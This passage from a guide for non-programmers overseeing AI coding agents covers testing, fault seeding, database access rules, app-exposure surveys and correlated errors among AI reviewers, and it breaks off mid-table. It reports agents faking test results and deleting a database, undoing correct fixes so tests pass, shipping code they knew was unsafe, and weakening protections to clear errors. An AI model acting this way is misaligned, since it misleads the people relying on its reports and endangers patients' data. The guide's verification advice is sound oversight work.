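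However, the approach works only if the comparison is complete. If the agent doesn't mention that a parent could read the notes, the direct design looks cheaper and equally safe. The manager might think of the notes herself, but Virk and Liu's participants often failed to apply what they knew about their own work when it came up in a technical setting. She would do better to finish listing the forbidden actions in her specification before she sees the agent's proposal, then ask how each design prevents them.

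The predicted consequences also have to be correct, and the code has to match the approved design. An agent may wrongly predict that a later change will be easy. The Phoenix Architecture concedes that experienced engineers can still find architectural problems in code that passes every automated check, and that nobody has a reliable mechanical test for whether the next ten changes will be easier or harder. So reviewing consequences cannot fully replace having someone read the code.

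The table below pairs each question about what the clinic wants (left) with one about whether a design will deliver it (right).

| The governor can settle | Approval mostly ratifies the agent's recommendation |
|---|---|
| May parents read staff notes about their child? | Do the access rules block every route to the notes? |
| How long can the clinic manage without the app? | Will this design recover within that time? |
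| Which companies may hold patient data? | Does any part of the app send data elsewhere? |
| How much may the app cost per month? | Will it stay within budget with ten times as many patients? |
| What is the clinic likely to need next year? | Will this structure make those changes easy? |

The manager can get evidence on some of the questions on the right. She can have the agent shut down the server on staging and time the recovery, or fill the staging database with ten times as many invented patients. Because the agent can write code quickly, she can ask for a rough version of each design and then request the same new feature in both. If one version needs far more work, she has found a difference that a written comparison might have gotten wrong.

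The access rules and the long-term structure are harder to judge, since a trial covers only the cases someone thought to include. If she has to approve these without independent evidence, she can at least write "agent's recommendation, not independently checked" in the decision record, so that an engineer who later spends an hour reviewing the app knows where to look first.

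## Finding out whether the software works

An agent can turn a sound design into faulty code. Since the clinic manager can't look for faults in the code, she has to rely on trying the app herself and on tests that agents write and run.

### What a trial on staging can show

The manager can check the software directly on staging. She can log in as Ana and see whether March 3 is the only appointment shown, then log in as Luis, as a parent and as a receptionist. She can cancel an appointment and check that it stays on the list. She will usually recognize an error on the screen because her specification states what should be there.

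But she will mostly try what she expects people to do, and some faults appear only after an unusual sequence of events. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. In a photo-sharing app, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately. It did from five of six starting points, including after an earlier unfollow, but it failed when the user had a follow request still pending from when the account was private. A similar fault could appear in the clinic app if a parent requests access to an 11-year-old's appointments and a receptionist confirms it after the child's twelfth birthday.

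Other faults appear only when two people use the software at once. Another of these applications stored successive versions of files. When two people saved changes at the same moment, the app accepted both, but one was missing from the history afterwards. Two receptionists could lose an edit to an appointment in the same way. The manager won't see this when she tries the app alone, and even two colleagues clicking together may miss the fraction of a second in which it happens. A test program can send both edits at once and repeat this hundreds of times.

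Staging also has few users. An app that opens quickly for the manager may stall on Monday morning when 300 patients open it. An agent can simulate that many users, but the result applies to the live system only if staging has about as much computing power. The manager learns even less about data loss from trying features on staging, because the records there are invented and the clinic's real backups aren't tested.

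### What decides whether a result is correct

The manager decides whether Ana's list is right by looking at it, but an automated test needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether a program's output is correct. The oracle is often just an expected result written into the test, such as "one appointment, on March 3". The difficulty of determining the correct result for each case is called the test oracle problem. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) says the problem is increasingly relevant because non-experts now rely on AI-generated code that they can't validate.

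A test can trigger a fault and still pass if its expected result is wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often this happens when AI writes both the code and the tests. They collected 6,066 faulty programs from five language models and selected AI-written tests that exercised as much of the code as possible. Depending on the selection method, the tests made 32 to 39 percent of the programs produce a wrong result but flagged only about 1 to 2 percent as faulty, mainly because the tests' expected results were also wrong.

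These were small programs written by mostly small, inexpensive models, and the researchers had excluded more than half of the faulty programs as easy to catch. The result therefore applies to the less obvious faults. Detection improved when a model wrote the expected results from the task description without seeing the faulty code, but it never exceeded about 30 percent.

### The same misunderstanding twice

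The clinic's specification lets patients see their appointments "from the past year". The manager means the last twelve months, but suppose the agent takes it to mean the current calendar year. It writes code that hides December's appointments in January, and a test that checks they are hidden, which passes. If the manager tries the app in June, she will notice the mistake only if one of her invented patients had an appointment in the second half of the previous year.

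The code and the test agree because they come from the same misreading. Faulty code can mislead a model even when it has the correct description. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models write tests from a task description and either correct or incorrect code. A correct program would pass 73.9 percent of the tests written with correct code, but only 47.1 percent of those written with incorrect code. The share of bugs the tests caught fell from 47.4 to 38.1 percent. For 41 tasks from real software projects, where the models were given only code, that share fell from 13.5 to 7.1 percent.

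The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long outdated, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. Still, about 72 percent of the tests were right when the models worked from the description alone, nearly as many as with correct code. If nobody knows whether the code is correct, it therefore seems safer to hide it from the agent that writes the tests. A less expected result was that a model's own code misled it only about half as much as code from elsewhere.

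*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026), a newer study, found that the problem persists. The researchers inserted small faults into changes from three large open-source projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write tests from the faulty code. Between 8 and 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, while only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. The model had no separate statement of what the code should do, which a governor with a good specification could provide.

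A test that treats a fault as correct behavior causes trouble when the fault is fixed. If someone corrects the clinic's January mistake, the agent's test fails, and the manager sees an error right after a good repair. An agent might then undo the repair to make the test pass. Shukla and colleagues describe a similar case in a chat application, where two parts of the code had conflicting rules about whether one member could remove another of equal rank. The written requirements showed which part was correct, but an agent that had worked only from the code proposed changing that part to match the wrong one.

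Such tests also tend to stay in the project. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, 83 to 91 percent of them still protected their fault at the end of the project history studied. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) compared 114,134 changes to Java projects. Changes made with coding agents added tests more often than other changes did, but modified or deleted existing tests less often. A growing number of tests is therefore weak evidence that the software is getting more reliable.

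Some tests leave out the part most likely to fail. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. If the clinic app sent appointment reminders, a test might use a fake email service that accepts every message. That test would pass even if the real service rejected them all.

### Breaking the software on purpose

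The healthcare operator recreated particular failures to see whether her tests noticed them. The general technique is called fault seeding, and a governor can direct it without reading the code:

1. Make a private copy of the app and run all the tests. They should pass, since otherwise a later failure could have an older cause.
2. Have an agent that did not write the tests make one harmful change, such as removing the check that stops Ana from opening Luis's appointments.
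3. Run the tests again. If one fails because of the change, the tests have caught the fault. If they all pass, they have missed it.
4. Undo the change, confirm that the tests pass again, and continue with the next fault.

The manager can base many of the faults on her specification. One change could let a receptionist delete an appointment, another could show an empty list when the app fails to load the data, and a third could convert a 10:00 phone consultation to London time.

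If she has 20 faults seeded and the tests catch 14, the detection rate is 14 ÷ 20, or 70 percent. The six misses are the most useful result, because she can ask for a new test for each. The percentage counts them equally, but if one of them is the missing access check, it should worry her more than a wrong time zone.

The 70 percent describes the tests, not how much of the app is correct. It is also a poor estimate of how many real faults the tests would catch. Even if the 20 faults were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 85 percent, and they aren't a random sample, because someone chose them. Hamidi and colleagues report that artificially seeded faults don't seem to resemble the mistakes AI models make, so tests that catch seeded faults may miss the AI's mistakes.

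Another limitation of fault seeding is that it treats the app's current behavior as correct. If one of the 20 changes happens to make December's appointments visible in January, the agent's mistaken test fails and the tally counts a fault as caught, even though the change fixed a bug.

### When results are missing

Even good tests are useful only if they run and report their results. Suppose the clinic schedules 40 checks every night, and one morning only 30 have reported, all of them passes. A dashboard that divides 30 by 30 shows 100 percent, but the manager can confirm passes for only 75 percent of the scheduled checks. The other ten may have passed or failed, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from 75 to 100 percent. The healthcare platform's report left out missing checks in the same way.

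The ten missing checks are also unlikely to be random. If the login page breaks, every check that starts by logging in may crash before it produces a result, so a serious fault could remove the checks that would have revealed it.

Tests can also reject software that works. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe an experiment on AI-written tests in which the program used to run them ran many valid tests incorrectly and recorded them as failures. If every failure had blocked a release, the most thorough set of tests would have blocked correct software in 14 of 15 cases. Once the tests ran properly, that number fell to 8. The researchers discovered the mistake only because a coding agent reported that the tests were at fault, not its code.

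A report with only "passed" and "failed" has no category for a check that didn't run. The clinic's report should read "30 passed, 0 failed, 10 without a result". To get these counts, it should compare the results with a list of planned checks stored separately from the program that runs them. Sion and April propose a similar report for each requirement, with "not verified" as a possible outcome.

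### Separate agents for code and tests

If one agent can put the same misreading into both the code and the tests, it makes sense to give the two jobs to different agents. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes how this works at HireNimbus, a company that runs websites, booking systems and payments for small service firms. An agent first expands each request into a contract, which states in detail who may do what, which rules must always hold and what happens when something goes wrong. One agent then writes code from the contract, and another writes tests from it without seeing the code or the coding agent's conversation.

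When a test fails, the system identifies the cause before changing anything. The code may have broken a clear rule, the contract may be incomplete or ambiguous, or the test environment may have malfunctioned. Rewriting the code helps only if it broke a rule. If the contract was unclear, the company clarifies it first.

In the first three to four weeks of use, the system produced 17 features and 18 sets of tests, and the company caught five faults or gaps before merging the changes into the main code. One feature let homeowners pay invoices through a mobile app. Its code passed the tests after two rounds but still calculated some amounts wrongly. It ignored deposits that customers had paid outside Stripe, the payment service, and did not apply discounts correctly. The app would still show $500 owing for a customer who had already paid $100 of a $500 bill in cash. The contract covered neither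 case, so one agent didn't build them and the other didn't test them.

This is an early report by the company's own staff, who also stepped in when the agents got stuck. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether a single agent would have caught the same five problems.

Sion and April's experiment provides a better comparison. Their coding agent built three small services five times each. Every version was correct, so Sion and April deliberately introduced 46 faults to measure how many the tests caught. The coding agent's own tests caught 85.1 percent on average. A separate agent running the same model wrote tests from the specification, then added more after seeing the code. Its tests caught 95.4 percent.

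The difference came from subtle cases that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, one service had to avoid charging twice when a customer repeated a payment, even after logging out and back in. The builder's tests never caught the seeded fault that broke this protection. But on one of the three services, the separate agent had no advantage. Replacing it with a model from another company also did no better than the builder's tests, although the researchers tried only one such model.

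The separate agent also raised at least one open question in 91 percent of runs when it worked from the specification alone. A governor can answer such questions herself, but she could do little with a list of suspicious lines of code.

Letting the testing agent see the code eventually is still worthwhile. Shukla and colleagues had one agent write rules from the requirements and then look for ways to break them in the code. A second agent worked from the code alone. Of the 169 likely faults they found, 56 were found only by the requirements-first agent and 43 only by the code-only agent. The requirements-first agent was better at finding errors in how features worked together over several steps. The code-only agent found more cases of mishandled input, such as a shop that treated an empty quantity field as an order for one item. An AI reviewer judged the faults, and people checked only a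 sample of 25.

The requirements-first agent also produced a list of its rules in ordinary language. The clinic manager could compare such a list with her specification and notice that nobody had tested what happens when a child turns 12. But if her specification lacks detail, the list probably will too.

### Whether tests save the governor any work

*Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-written tests often shift the work of verification instead of reducing it. Developers rarely write tests before prompting an AI tool, so the AI usually writes both the code and the tests, and the tests are not independent evidence. Users must then check the code and also whether the tests match what they wanted. The paper adds that unit tests, which check small pieces of code, can be a poor fit for non-technical users. It recommends evidence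 that people can interpret directly, such as visual previews and interactive summaries.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is convincing for tests that exist only as code. The clinic manager can't verify anything from a message that 212 tests passed. She is better off if each important test comes with a plain-language example, as in the Gherkin format. She can check "Ana sees only March 3" in seconds, and the computer can repeat the test after every change. Wang and colleagues accept that tests are valuable when they record a requirement once so that nobody has to keep checking it.

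The manager still has to decide whether the examples cover enough, and to trust the code behind them. Visual previews solve only part of this problem, because they can show Ana's list but not a lost edit or an unusable backup.

### Evidence a governor can ask for

The manager can request all of the following without reading code. Each item proves something fairly narrow.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
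|---|---|---|
| Her own trial of every example in the specification | The app gave the right results for those users and dates | Unusual histories, crowds and simultaneous edits |
| A plain-language list of tested rules | Which rules the agent intended to test | Whether the tests do what the list describes |
| A test that fails when an agent removes the access check and passes when it is back | The test notices that particular fault | Other routes to the same records |
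| The number of checks planned, passed, failed and without a result, with the time of the run | Whether any planned check is missing | Whether the expected results are right |
| 200 pairs of simultaneous edits, each edit either saved or refused with a warning | No edit disappeared in those trials | Other actions and rarer timing |
| A trial with 300 simulated patients | Staging coped with that load | Whether the live system has the same capacity |
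| A backup restored into an empty database | That backup was usable and contained the records she looked for | Later backups and records she didn't check |

For the automated items, she should ask for the test program's own output, not just the agent's summary. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) recounts that the agent in the Replit incident reportedly produced false test results as well as deleting the database.

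Restoring a backup deserves the most effort, because testing features on staging can't replace it. The hosting company or a trusted technician should do the restoration, to keep the real records away from the coding agent. The manager can then look for a recent appointment and compare the total number of appointments with the live system's total at the time of the backup. She should also write down how long the restoration took, because if it took nine hours, the clinic needs a way to work from paper for a day.

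## Security failures that the governor cannot see

Successfully restoring a backup shows that the clinic can recover its records, but it doesn't show who else can read them. An app can show each patient the right appointments and still give everyone's appointments to a stranger who bypasses its pages.

### One table, with and without row-level security

Suppose the clinic had chosen the design in which each patient's browser queries the database directly, and that the table of appointments has three rows:

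| Patient | Account number | Appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 101 | March 3 |
| Luis | 102 | March 5 |
| Mr. Ortiz | 103 | March 9 |

When Ana opens the app, her browser sends the database a request and two credentials. One is the app's public key, which is the same for every visitor and can be read by anyone in the page's code. The other is a login token, which proves the request comes from account 101.

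Row-level security attaches a rule to the table, such as "a logged-in user may read a row if its account number is her own". The database checks each row against the rule before returning it. If Ana's browser requests all appointments, only the first row matches, so she gets only the March 3 appointment. A visitor who hasn't logged in has the public key but no token, so no rows match and the visitor gets an empty list.

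With row-level security off, the database skips this check. Under Supabase's old defaults, it would then return whatever the request asked for.

| Request | Row-level security on | Row-level security off |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's page asks for Ana's appointments | March 3 | March 3 |
| Someone logged in as Ana asks for all appointments | March 3 | All three |
| Someone who hasn't logged in asks for all appointments | Nothing | All three |

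When the manager tries the app on staging, she makes only the request in the top line, where the two columns are the same.

Supabase uses a permission called a grant, separate from row-level security, to decide whether a type of visitor can access a table at all. The old default grants let even anonymous visitors read, add, change and delete rows, so row-level security was all that stopped a stranger from deleting Luis's appointment.

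A rule can also be switched on and still fail to protect the data. If it lets any logged-in user read every row, it blocks anonymous visitors, but anyone who can register as a patient can read the full list. The clinic's real rule would be more complicated than the one above because it also has to admit parents and receptionists, and each exception is another chance to let in too many people.

### Moltbook

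Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became widely known in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code", explaining that he had a vision for the technical architecture and that AI had built it. This is close to how a governor works, though he may have been able to read the code.

*Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed Moltbook like ordinary visitors and within minutes found the public key to its Supabase database. The key would have been harmless with row-level security, but Moltbook had none, so about 4.75 million records were open to anyone. They included about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which a stranger could have used to post as any agent on the site. Some of the agents' private messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the fault also put another company's service at risk.

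The repair took several attempts over just more than three hours, counted from the first message to the founder. The first fix closed three tables and the second closed several more. Wiz then found that anyone could still edit any post, and proved it by changing one. Six minutes after Moltbook blocked that, the researchers found more open tables, including one with the email addresses of people waiting for a new product. If the founder had stopped after the first fix, he could reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

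Wiz traced all of this to a single configuration setting. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered the fault independently, so it can't have been hard to find.

### Public apps and exposed data

In 2026, three security firms tried to count how many AI-built apps are open in this way. The Israeli firm RedAccess looked at apps and websites made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* and SOFX's *RedAccess Finds 5,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Leaking Corporate and Medical Data* (2026) cover its results. Cornelißen's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that Crissy Field, a Hamburg firm working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, sampled Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) covers Claroc's study of apps built by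 chatting with Grok, the AI assistant made by SpaceXSI (formerly xAI).

An owner may want an app to have no login, as with a restaurant menu or a game. The number of open apps therefore has to be distinguished from the number that expose private information.

| Survey | What the firm examined | Open without a login | Possibly or clearly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedAccess, May | 380,000 publicly accessible apps and sites | All of them, by selection | About 5,000 according to Axios, close to 2,000 according to SOFX |
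| Crissy Field, November | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase, out of 159,041 found | 24,664 sent database records to any visitor | 7,403 sent records containing email addresses |
| Claroc, November | 37,571 Grok-built apps | 35,578 | About 1 in 10 of the open apps, with roughly 2 percent rated serious |

The two accounts of RedAccess's survey differ on what the 5,000 apps were. Axios says they contained sensitive corporate data, which puts the sensitive share at 1.3 percent. SOFX says they were apps without any login and that a smaller number, 0.5 percent of the total, seemed to expose real private data. Axios verified several cases itself, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers.

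Crissy Field's figure looks much worse, at 21 percent of the projects using Supabase, but an email address is a weak sign of a leak. The firm acknowledges that some were public contact addresses or test data, and that the archive is not a representative sample of Lovable apps. It also sells security testing. However, its researchers found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and a forum that exposed over 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. They didn't download whole databases, so the exposed collections may be larger than they saw.

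Most of the open Grok apps were games, landing pages and calculators. The serious exceptions included an intensive care briefing on a single patient and a contractor's timesheet whose code contained every employee's password. Staff at SpaceXSI and the social network X, who work for the company that makes Grok, had built 24 of the open apps. One of these held a confidential plan for training a new salesperson.

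The platforms dispute much of the criticism. Replit's Amjad Masad told Axios that public apps are expected to be reachable and that users can make them private with one click. Base44 said that the owners of two allegedly exposed apps had made them public on purpose. Both Base44 and Lovable complained that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Netlify didn't respond. Lovable called the problem industry-wide in reply to the later Handelsblatt findings. SpaceXSI took down its own staff's apps but, according to Claroc, not those of other users.

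These replies are reasonable when an app's owner understood the setting, but less convincing when the owner had asked for a login and believed it worked. Claroc built a test app of this kind, a customer list for a sales team of four. Without being asked, Grok added buttons for signing in with Google or X. But when someone signed in, its code added them to the team before checking whether they belonged to it, so the check always passed. An uninvited account could view every customer, and it edited one record and deleted another. The four team members would have seen an app that asked them to sign in and then let them in, as it should.

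### An audit of 200 live apps

These surveys looked at apps from the outside, mostly for one type of fault. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, also examined the code. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project and found 74,800 repositories. After removing tutorials and very small or very large projects, they kept only those where AI had made the first version and at least 90 percent of both the changes and the lines of code. That left 9,041 apps, nearly all of them web apps. Of the web apps, 984 were live online, and they drew 200 of these at random.

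Two AI coding agents, each working with two sets of security instructions, audited every app and filed 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Another agent then tried to confirm each suspected flaw with a harmless test. Two of the researchers reviewed what remained and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186. As a check, two outside security experts audited 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found nothing the agents had missed.

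Of the 200 apps, 182 had at least one flaw, with a median of six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. The most common type, broken access control, affected 64 percent of the apps. It lets people see or do things they have no right to. More than three-quarters of these flaws were in server code, which the clinic's better design relies on for its checks.

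More than half of the flaws, 658, broke a safety rule that nobody had stated, such as having the server verify who is making a request. This fits how hard it is to specify a requirement one has never heard of. In another 110 cases, the agent had added a protection in one place but not in others. One app checked for an access key on its new functions but not on 11 older ones.

The agents had also introduced 50 flaws by leaving work unfinished. In one live app, the login looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password, and the code contained a note to add the check later. The app's owner would have logged in with her correct password and suspected nothing.

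The finding that 91 percent of the apps had a flaw is solid for this sample but only a rough guide to what governors build, because the sample consists of projects with public code and mixes non-programmers with professionals who chose to let an AI do the work. An exploitable flaw also does not mean that any data leaked, and some of these apps may have had hardly any users.

### The same tasks, run again

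Deng and colleagues then tested what makes an agent less likely to produce such flaws. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. The baseline was a short request, like one a non-expert might write, to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model. They changed one thing at a time and ran each version three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

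| Change from the starting point | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asking for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Giving the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Using a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Using a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Writing a detailed, technical request | 45.7% |

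All 70 tasks had gone wrong once before, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary tasks. Newer models may also do better. The differences between the rows are more informative, and some are encouraging for a governor. Asking for production-ready code in a few ordinary words more than halved the number of flaws and worked about as well as a ready-made set of security instructions.

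The phrase mainly helped with the unstated rules. Flaws of that type came back in 16 of 66 runs without the phrase and in 4 of 66 with it. But where the original flaw had come from an unsafe instruction, the number rose from 1 to 3 of 12 runs. In one such project, a rule file contained an instruction for the agent to disguise a secret key by shifting its letters along the alphabet and then publish it with the code. Deng and colleagues suggest that the phrase prompts an agent to supply missing protections, but not to overrule an explicit request. That is plausible, although a difference of two runs could easily be chance.

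The detailed technical request did worst. The researchers concluded from the agents' working records that the agents had followed the technical details literally and used less judgment. A clinic manager who copies expert-sounding instructions from the internet could therefore make her app less safe. She is better off stating the result she needs, for instance that no patient can open another patient's appointment, and leaving the method to the agent.

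In 123 of the 560 combinations of a flaw and a setup, the agent produced the flaw in some of the three identical runs and avoided it in others. A colleague at another clinic getting a safe login from the same request is therefore weak evidence that this clinic's login is safe. A security test of the current version also reveals little about a part that the agent rebuilds next month.

In 90 of the 434 runs that produced a flaw, the agent had recognized the risk and delivered the unsafe code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. Without reading code, a governor can ask for a plain-language list of every warning the agent gave and every task it put off, and refuse to release the app until each item is either fixed or harmless enough for her to accept. She might still miss some, because the agent compiles the list. Deng and colleagues recommend an enforced limit, in which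 the software running the agent automatically stops the work when a known risk is unresolved.

### The missing comparison with professional software

None of these studies measured whether professionals would have built safer apps. Companies that sell software also leave databases open. In October 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* that CitySourced, a supplier of government software, had kept a database that anyone with a browser could open.

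Deng and colleagues print figures from OWASP next to their own but warn against comparing the two directly, because the data differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. They list broken access control in 3.74 percent of OWASP's applications and 64 percent of their own. Four AI audits of one app, followed by a human review, will probably find more flaws than a routine scan would.

UpGuard, another security firm, checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, regardless of who built them, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a vendor's page. Anyone could read tables in 16,326 of the databases, or about 5 percent, and 9,104 of those held personal data. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard's researchers blame apps designed by coding agents, but the total doesn't separate those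 from apps that people wrote. It also can't be compared with Crissy Field's 21 percent, because UpGuard checked each database only for a table called "users" and would presumably have missed a clinic's table called "patients".

A fair comparison would run the same audit on professionally built apps of similar size, age and purpose. The result would help a manager decide whether to hire a developer. But a manager who already keeps patients' records in an AI-built app needs to know whether outsiders can get into that app, and she can't learn that from an average for other people's software.

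### Safe defaults

A platform that is closed by default is the remedy that requires the least of a governor. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents now create 60 percent of Supabase's new databases. Supabase now applies its closed default to older projects too, so a new table has no grants until someone adds them.

This changes how visible a mistake is. If the agent forgets row-level security on an open table, the app works and nobody notices. Forgetting the grant on a closed table is much safer for a manager who judges software by using it, because the page can't load its data and she sees an error the first time she tries it.

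The agent still has to respond to the error properly. Supabase's error message includes the command to add the missing grant, which the company presents as a way for agents to correct themselves. In the published example, that command opens the table to anonymous visitors. Supabase tells users to treat the grant, row-level security and the rules for each table "as a unit", but an agent that runs only the suggested command would recreate the old exposure. This is a realistic worry, because 100 of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found came from agents weakening a protection to clear an error.

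Defaults matter for sharing as well. When Claroc's researchers published an app with Grok, the option "Anyone with the link" was already selected, whereas ChatGPT's app builder started with "Only me". Strangers can find a shared app even if its link is hard to guess, as with the four random words Grok suggests for a name, though people may think of such a link as private. Opening an app makes the visitor's computer look up its address, and some services record these lookups and let their customers search them. Claroc found many of the apps by methods of this kind.

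Default settings that block access protect an app only until its owner needs to let other people in. The sales team's list would have been safe if it had stayed private, but then only one of the four could have used it. The owner of an older app also has to check for tables that were open before Supabase's change.

### Scans and outside tests

Lovable runs a quick scan for missing access rules and other problems whenever a user publishes an app. A more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it. The company writes that the scans can't guarantee complete security. It would be useful to know how many of the apps in Crissy Field's survey had passed a scan.

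Other services scan a live app from outside. RowShield's *Free Supabase Security Probe* states the limits of one such service. The free version runs two of the vendor's nine checks, looking for tables that an anonymous visitor can read and for secret keys left in the page. It can't read the access rules, so it can't tell whether one of them lets everybody through. If the clinic's rule allowed any logged-in user to read every appointment, this scan would find nothing wrong.

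When a scan finds something, the manager will probably ask the agent to repair it. She should then have the scan repeated, because the agent's report that it has applied a fix does not prove that the fix worked. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks projects against 50 rules for safe operation and reruns the relevant check after every repair. In a trial on 23 sample projects, the repeated checks rejected 25 of 237 fixes reported as applied, or about one in ten.

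Testing with several accounts catches more than an anonymous scan. Cornelißen recommends trying the app with an account that should have no rights. The manager can do some of this herself on staging by registering as a new patient and checking what she can see. But someone with technical skills has to send requests that the app's pages never send, such as a request for Luis's appointment while logged in as Ana.

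A few hours of such testing by an independent person would probably help the clinic more than another scan. The manager can write the assignment because her specification already lists the forbidden actions, which should all fail. She can also understand the results if the tester reports each attempt in a sentence, such as "Logged in as Ana, asked for Luis's appointment, received nothing". The tester should use invented patients and try to change and delete records as well as read them.

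Crissy Field advises such a review before real customer data goes into an app and again after major changes. At Moltbook, each repair left something else open, so the tester should repeat the full list of attempts after every fix.

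## Relying on the AI to review, explain and maintain its own work

An outside tester gives the clinic manager evidence that doesn't come from the AI, but most of her other information about the code does. The coding agent that wrote the software (the generator) also writes the progress report she reads before a release, explains the app when something puzzles her, and repairs it when it breaks. If she wants a second opinion, she usually asks another AI model, or the same model in a new conversation. An engineer can check what the AI says by reading the code.

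If an agent misreads a requirement when writing both the code and its tests, the same mistake can also affect everything it tells the person directing it. For example, an agent that takes "children under 12" to include 12-year-olds will build the parents' access that way, report the rule as finished and, if asked, explain that the app follows the specification.

### What a second reviewer adds

A reviewing agent that hasn't seen the builder's reasons for a shortcut has to judge the code as it stands. Whether it catches what an earlier check missed depends on how alike their mistakes are:

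P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 20 percent of what the first missed, so 4 percent of all faults get past both (0.20 × 0.20). If the second instead misses 70 percent of what the first missed, 14 percent get past both (0.20 × 0.70). The second reviewer's overall miss rate can be 20 percent in both cases, because in the worse case more of the faults it catches are ones the first already caught. The manager can't tell the cases apart, since she gets two favorable reviews either way.

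*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested different second reviewers on 30 pieces of work by a Claude model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by new Claude sessions together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by a new Claude session and one by another company's model together found 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

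Starting a new session helped surprisingly little. On a score that rewards correct findings and penalizes false alarms, reviews in a new session reached 28.6 percent and reviews in the original conversation reached 27.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The new sessions also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting a new session. Song is the study's only author and could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews. Still, even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the errors, far more than in the example above.

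### Why models make the same mistakes

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the errors were independent.

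Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A governor can remove some of these ambiguities herself. For example, if the manager writes "until the day before the child's twelfth birthday", the builder and the reviewer are less likely to misread the rule in the same way.

Combining programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the improvement possible if the programs' errors had been independent. When all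 the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible improvement.

The same pattern appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models, largely on multiple-choice questions. Song notes that in one of the paper's datasets, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

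These results matter for anyone who consults several models, as the healthcare operator did with her council. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A governor should therefore read a lone dissenting answer carefully instead of counting votes, although she may be unable to tell whether it is right.

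### When a reviewer repairs the code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on mistakes that AI models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
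|---|---|---|---|---|---|
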